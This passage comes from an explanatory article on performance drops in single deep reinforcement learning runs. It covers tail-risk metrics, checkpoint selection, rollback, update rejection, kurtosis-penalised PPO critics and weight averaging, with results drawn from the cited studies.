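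The tenth percentile has its own weakness, because a small change in the share of bad policies can change it abruptly. In the 2022 results, WSBC scored −243 on one dataset, but −63 and −69 on the two datasets with slightly more or less exploration. At least a tenth of its late policies must have been very bad on the first dataset. If 11% of policies score −243 and the rest score −66, the tenth percentile is −243, but it rises to −66 if only 9% score −243, although the risk to the user is almost the same. Also reporting the share of policies below an acceptable score would help.

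### The same curve with different risks

Imagine two algorithms whose averaged curves both level off at 4,500:

- With the steady algorithm, every late score comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 4,500 and a standard deviation of 150.
- With the risky algorithm, each late score is 5,000 with a probability of 87.5% and 1,000 with a probability of 12.5%, independently of the others.

The mean for the risky algorithm is 0.875 × 5,000 + 0.125 × 1,000 = 4,500. With ten runs and a window of ten evaluations, neighbouring points on its curve typically differ by about 59. That is about 1% of an axis from 0 to 6,000, so a reader would see two nearly flat lines at the same level.

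Suppose a policy is useful only if it scores at least 4,000.

| Summary | Steady | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Median | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Typical maximum of one run over 200 evaluations | 4,910 | 5,000 |
| Tenth percentile | 4,310 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the final policy scores below 4,000 | 0.04% | 12.5% |

The algorithms have the same mean, but the risky one has a higher median and maximum. Someone who has to use the final policy untested would see the risk only in the last two rows. If a company trained eight agents with the risky algorithm and put each in a different machine, there would be a 66% chance that at least one was bad.

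### If the user can test the policy

A user who can test policies and keep checkpoints avoids much of this risk. If the risky algorithm's final policy scores 1,000, they can go back to the previous checkpoint. The chance that the last three checkpoints are all bad is 0.125³, or about 0.2%. This user should prefer the risky algorithm, because it will almost always give them a policy that scores 5,000 instead of 4,500.

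Keeping checkpoints helps less if bad scores come in long slumps, and not at all if the 12.5% are runs that never learned. Testing would still keep the user from deploying a bad policy, but replacing it would take a new training run.

A few episodes are enough to tell a score of 1,000 from one of 5,000, but choosing between similar policies takes many. The final score should also come from tests that weren't used to choose the policy. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains language models to work in a computer terminal, chooses each method's checkpoint on one set of tasks and reports its score on another. According to its appendix, a method that gets worse late in training can still receive the score of an earlier checkpoint. This comparison is fair for users who can select checkpoints in the same way, but the score overstates the performance anyone else would get.

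Echevarrieta and colleagues note that many software implementations simply return the final policy. In their 2026 experiments with PPO, taking the final policy, the best of those tested periodically, or the policy picked by other common rules could mean choosing one considerably worse than the best available. They recommend a separate validation step with a limit on how much computation it uses.

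In other settings, testing is impossible or too expensive. An operator may have records from a turbine but no accurate simulator, and a bad policy could damage the machine during its first test. Estimating a policy's score from recorded data alone would solve this, but in 2022 Swazinna and colleagues described reliable offline evaluation and selection as open problems.

Even safe tests take time on real hardware. If a robot chooses 20 actions per second, a 1,000-step episode lasts 50 seconds and a ten-episode evaluation takes more than eight minutes. Repeating the 200 evaluations of the 2018 TD3 experiments would take about 28 hours, not counting the time to reset the robot or repair it after falls. Testing only the last three checkpoints would take 25 minutes, which is often practical if a fall does little damage. Testing is also less useful if conditions change after deployment or the agent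 keeps learning while in use, because the results then apply to a situation or policy that no longer exists.

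## Can training be changed so that single runs are smooth?

On current evidence, single runs can be made only partly smooth. Saving good policies during training gives the user a steadier policy, but training can be as erratic as before. Several changes to training itself have made policies less fragile in experiments, but none of those experiments measured whether a run's score then halves less often.

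### Saving the best policy so far

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced TD7, an extension of TD3, in the same 2023 paper in which they measured TD3's 30% drop rate. TD7 adds a learned representation of states and actions, a rule for replaying surprising experience more often, and checkpoints. It also adds behaviour cloning, but only for offline training.

To score one policy at a time, TD7 postpones the updates that TD3 would make during an episode:

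1. Hold the current policy fixed and play up to 20 training episodes with it.
2. Keep track of its lowest return. If that falls to the saved policy's score or below, stop playing.
3. If the policy completes all 20 episodes and its lowest return beats the saved score, save a copy of the policy with that return as its score.
4. Make one training update for every step played, then go back to step 1 with the new policy.

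TD7 uses the saved policy only in test evaluations. The current policy still collects all the training data.

Scoring a policy by its worst episode is strict. Suppose any fall takes the return below the saved score. A policy that falls in 1% of its episodes then has an 82% chance of getting through 20 of them, but one that falls in 10% has only a 12% chance. Stopping early also rejects bad policies quickly, since one that falls in half of its episodes is rejected after two on average.

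The 20 episodes are part of training, so checkpoints need no extra simulation. However, using 20 episodes to assess each policy slows early learning, because the agent explores for longer with an outdated policy. TD7 therefore assesses each policy on a single episode for the first 750,000 steps. When it switches to 20 episodes, it multiplies the saved score by 0.9, in case the saved policy scored well by chance in its one episode.

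In one experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues allowed up to 50 episodes per assessment from the start. After 300,000 steps, this version scored 6,658 ± 1,309 on HalfCheetah, compared with 15,031 ± 401 for the standard one. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so only six full assessments fit into 300,000 steps. Stopping assessments early helps least when the agent is improving quickly, because each new policy tends to beat the saved one. By five million steps, the slower version was only 3% behind.

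The next table shows TD7's scores at five million steps, with 95% confidence intervals from ten runs.

| Task | With checkpoints | Without checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 18,165 ± 255 | 18,328 ± 331 |
| Hopper | 4,075 ± 225 | 3,851 ± 372 |
| Walker2d | 7,397 ± 454 | 6,519 ± 209 |
| Ant | 10,133 ± 966 | 10,388 ± 1,024 |
| Humanoid | 10,281 ± 588 | 9,521 ± 820 |

Only the 13% gain on Walker2d is clearly larger than the uncertainty. The gains on Hopper and Humanoid could be due to chance, and there was no gain on HalfCheetah or Ant. But the mean is a poor test of this method. If brief drops lower a run's average by only about 2%, as in the earlier calculation for TD3, removing all of them would barely raise the mean.

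Fujimoto and colleagues also separated the choice of policy from the rest of TD7 by training agents in the same way but testing the current policy instead of the saved one. On Hopper at one million steps, the current policy scored 2,940 ± 636 and the saved policy 3,512 ± 315. Those intervals imply standard deviations between runs of about 1,030 and 510. The interval was also narrower with the saved policy on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, though slightly wider on Ant. We would expect this if some of the current policies were in a dip when tested, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

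Adding checkpoints to TD3 itself had mixed results. On Hopper at one million steps, they raised the mean from 3,226 to 3,414 and cut the interval from ±315 to ±77. On Walker2d, the mean fell from 3,946 to 3,266. Fujimoto and colleagues measured their drop rate over the last million steps of five-million-step runs, but they don't give results for TD3 with checkpoints at five million steps.

The paper does plot five individual seeds of TD7 with and without checkpoints, which is closer to the evidence we need. But it smooths its curves over ten evaluations unless it states otherwise, and this plot's caption doesn't mention smoothing. If the usual window applies, a score that halves for one evaluation appears as a 5% dip. A drop rate for TD7 with and without checkpoints would have been more informative.

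Even an unsmoothed curve would show only the saved policy. Suppose a run saves a policy that scores 5,000 at two million steps and never beats it. The curve stays near 5,000 for the next three million steps, varying only with evaluation noise, even if the policy in training collapses and never recovers. Someone who trains a real robot this way would get a good final policy, but the robot could still fall over many times during training.

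### When training returns don't identify the best policy

TD7 assumes that a policy with good training returns will also do well in tests. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) describes a case where this fails. A humanoid robot had to balance on one leg while following a reference motion. Training reward levelled off, but success in validation tests varied widely from one checkpoint to the next and was almost uncorrelated with training reward.

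The researchers tested every checkpoint on a benchmark and put the best one on a real robot. That checkpoint was neither the last one nor the one with the highest training reward. Its benchmark score is probably a little too high, since they used the same benchmark to choose it.

Testing every checkpoint thoroughly can take many episodes. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of learning to balance a pole on a cart, recommends a short test of each policy during training and then a longer test of the best candidates. With 200 checkpoints, testing each for one episode and then the top ten for 50 episodes takes 700 episodes, compared with 10,000 if every checkpoint gets 50. The second stage matters because the policy that did best in its single evaluation was not necessarily the best on further testing.

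Echevarrieta and colleagues point out that poor policy selection also wastes training time. If the policy a researcher reports is no better than one the run reached much earlier, the training in between did not improve the result.

### Undoing bad updates

A saved policy can also be a place to restart training. Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, alternate 30 training episodes with 20 evaluation episodes and compare the current policy with every earlier checkpoint. For each comparison they calculate

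ρ = share of the 20 × 20 pairs of episodes in which the current policy scored higher

If the lowest ρ is below 0.1, they restore the checkpoint that beat the current policy by the widest margin. Because ρ depends only on which score in each pair is higher, one extreme return can't trigger a rollback.

This threshold catches only drops that affect most episodes. Suppose the current policy performs as well as an earlier one except that it falls in a share f of its episodes. The expected ρ is then (1 − f)/2, which is below 0.1 only if f is above 80%. A policy that falls in half of its episodes could lose nearly half of its average return, and training would usually continue.

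Dasagi and colleagues tested the method with settings varied randomly between 50% and 150% of their normal values. It improved DDPG on five of six tasks but made no significant difference to TD3. The TD3 result seems reasonable if TD3's drops are mostly brief, because thirty full-length training episodes take 30,000 steps and a brief drop can start and end between checks. In their experiments DDPG had more trouble recovering by itself, so rollback could help it more.

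The evaluations take up 20 of every 50 episodes. The agent also learns from these episodes, and Dasagi and colleagues count them in the one-million-step training budget, but the policy has to stay fixed while they run.

A stricter approach is to reject any update that seems to make the policy worse. *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues, 2025) compares the old and new policies after each round of training. The simplest version of the method keeps whichever has the higher average return. Another version also tests a blend of the two policies' weights and keeps the best of the three.

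They trained DDPG, PPO and TRPO on eight tasks for 100,000 steps, with five seeds. Choosing the best of three raised DDPG's average final return on all eight tasks, but raised PPO's and TRPO's on only three each. On Hopper, TRPO's average fell from 1,196 to 724. PPO and TRPO already limit the size of each update, so rejection may prevent fewer harmful changes and may sometimes block useful ones.

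Another problem is noise in the comparisons. Ahmed and colleagues used five episodes per policy. Their theory guarantees that every estimate is within ε of the true return, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of episodes E satisfies

E ≥ (B² / 2ε²) × ln(2T/δ)

where B is the highest possible return and T is the number of updates they check. Each round took 10,000 steps, so a run had ten rounds. An error of at most 5% of B, with 95% confidence, would require about 1,200 episodes per policy.

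Ahmed and colleagues note that this is a worst-case figure and that real returns vary much less. But when they tried different numbers of episodes for DDPG on Hopper, learning was still noisy with 10 or 20, worked best with 50 to 100, and became slow with 200. Five episodes therefore look like too few, at least on that task.

The runs were also too short to show much about drops late in training. On Walker2d, DDPG's average score rose from 114 to 268, while trained agents in other experiments score thousands. A method that helps an agent early in training may not prevent a competent agent's performance from dropping later.

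### Moving away from fragile policies

A policy can score well in every test and still be one update away from failure. Rahn and colleagues therefore judge an update by how the new policy would respond to further updates. Their 2023 procedure starts from a TD3 policy that is already trained:

1. Apply many different random updates to copies of the current policy. Test each result and average the worst 10% of the returns.
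2. Make one proposed update, then estimate the same average for the new policy.
3. Accept the update if the new average is at least (1 − δ) times the old one, where δ is a small tolerance. Otherwise, undo it.

The average of the worst 10% favours policies that score well and rarely fail. An alternative would be to minimise the left-tail probability, the chance that an update cuts the return by more than half, but a robot that barely moves has little return to lose and could look perfectly safe by that measure.

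After 40 gradient steps, this procedure had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 updates did from the same starting policies. Rahn and colleagues used at least ten policies on each of four tasks and repeated the procedure five times per policy. This is good evidence that safer policies often lie close to fragile ones, but it doesn't show that whole training runs would become smooth, because a full run makes far more than 40 updates.

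Using the procedure throughout a full run would take too much computation to be practical. With 100 sample updates per estimate, each proposed update would need 200 test episodes, and 40 proposals would need 8,000, four times as many as an entire run of the 2018 TD3 experiments. Checking all of the roughly 500,000 actor updates in a one-million-step run would take about 100 million episodes. The procedure makes more sense as a final step after training, to move a good policy somewhere safer before anyone uses it.

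In January 2026, Jabs and colleagues proposed a cheaper method for PPO. PPO's critic normally predicts one number, the expected return. They replace it with a critic that predicts 51 quantiles, which describe the whole range of likely returns. They then use the shape of that distribution to adjust the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. One version penalises skewness, or lopsidedness. The other penalises kurtosis, which is high when extreme outcomes are unusually common:

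Â ← Â − w × Kurt(Z(s))

Here Â is the advantage, Z(s) is the predicted distribution in state s, and w sets the strength of the penalty.

The table gives the standard deviation of returns after one more update, averaged over ten seeds. A lower number means a less fragile policy.

| Task | PPO | PPO with update rejection | New critic, no penalty | New critic, kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
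| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2d | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 |

The kurtosis penalty narrowed the spread by 75% on both Walker2d and Hopper, and Jabs and colleagues describe the average returns there as comparable. On HalfCheetah, the spread grew by 56%. The new critic alone made training on Walker2d much less stable, so the improvement on Walker2d must come from the penalty.

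It isn't obvious why the penalty works. As printed, the formula depends on the state but not on the action, so it subtracts the same amount from the advantage of every action in a state. In a basic policy-gradient method, that doesn't change the average update. The effect would have to come from something less direct, such as PPO's clipping, and the paper doesn't discuss this.

A narrower spread after single updates should mean fewer sudden drops during training, but Jabs and colleagues didn't measure those drops. Normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal signals, are another easy change, but they helped PPO more consistently than SAC in Tanaka and Mahmood's 2026 experiments.

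### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging combines many versions of the policy into one network. In 2018, Nikishin, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Improving Stability in Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weight Averaging*, kept a separate running average of the weights:

w_avg ← (n × w_avg + w) / (n + 1)

where w is the current set of weights and n is the number of sets already in the average. The experimenter tests the averaged network, while training continues from the ordinary weights.

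The average of several good networks need not be a good network. In an interpolation experiment by Rahn and colleagues, blends of two policies from the same run almost never collapsed, which suggests why averaging within a run often works. An equal average gives old versions of the network as much weight as recent ones, so it makes most sense once learning has slowed.

Nikishin and colleagues trained DDPG for 1.4 million steps, then for another 400,000 with and without weight averaging. They added the current weights to the average every 2,000 steps, so the final average contained about 200 versions. The averaged weights scored higher on all four MuJoCo tasks, for example 2,457 instead of 1,803 on Walker2d. But each task had only three runs, and the Hopper scores were 613 ± 683 without averaging and 1,615 ± 1,143 with it, where ± gives the standard deviation.

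They also plot an example run of A2C on a pole-balancing task. The ordinary agent reaches a near-perfect score but often loses it. In a separate average over five runs, the agent with averaged weights climbs gradually to the maximum score and stays there.

More recent results are less consistent when the averaged weights feed back into training. *Echo* (2026) uses a moving average of a helper policy's weights to choose the actions in the critic's learning targets. This raised the final mean return by 210 on Hopper and 369 on Ant, and reduced the variation between seeds. But on Walker, the version without averaging scored 687 higher and varied less.

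### What each method costs and shows

The table compares the extra cost of each method with the single-run evidence for it.

| Method | Effect on training | Extra cost | Single-run evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD7 checkpoints | Policy stays fixed during assessment | No extra episodes, but slower early learning if assessments are long | Five individual seeds, possibly with smoothing |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier policy after a large drop | 20 evaluation episodes for every 30 training episodes | None; curves average over runs |
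| Reward profiling | Rejects or blends updates that lower the score | About 20% more running time for the best-of-three version | None in the main comparison, which averages five seeds |
| Update rejection | Rejects updates that make the policy more fragile | Hundreds of test episodes per update if each estimate uses 100 samples | Individual policies before and after the procedure, but no training curves |
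| Kurtosis penalty | Changes the advantage in every PPO update | No extra episodes; a larger critic and a penalty weight to tune | None; results average ten seeds |
| Weight averaging, 2018 version | None | A second copy of the weights | One example run of A2C on pole balancing |
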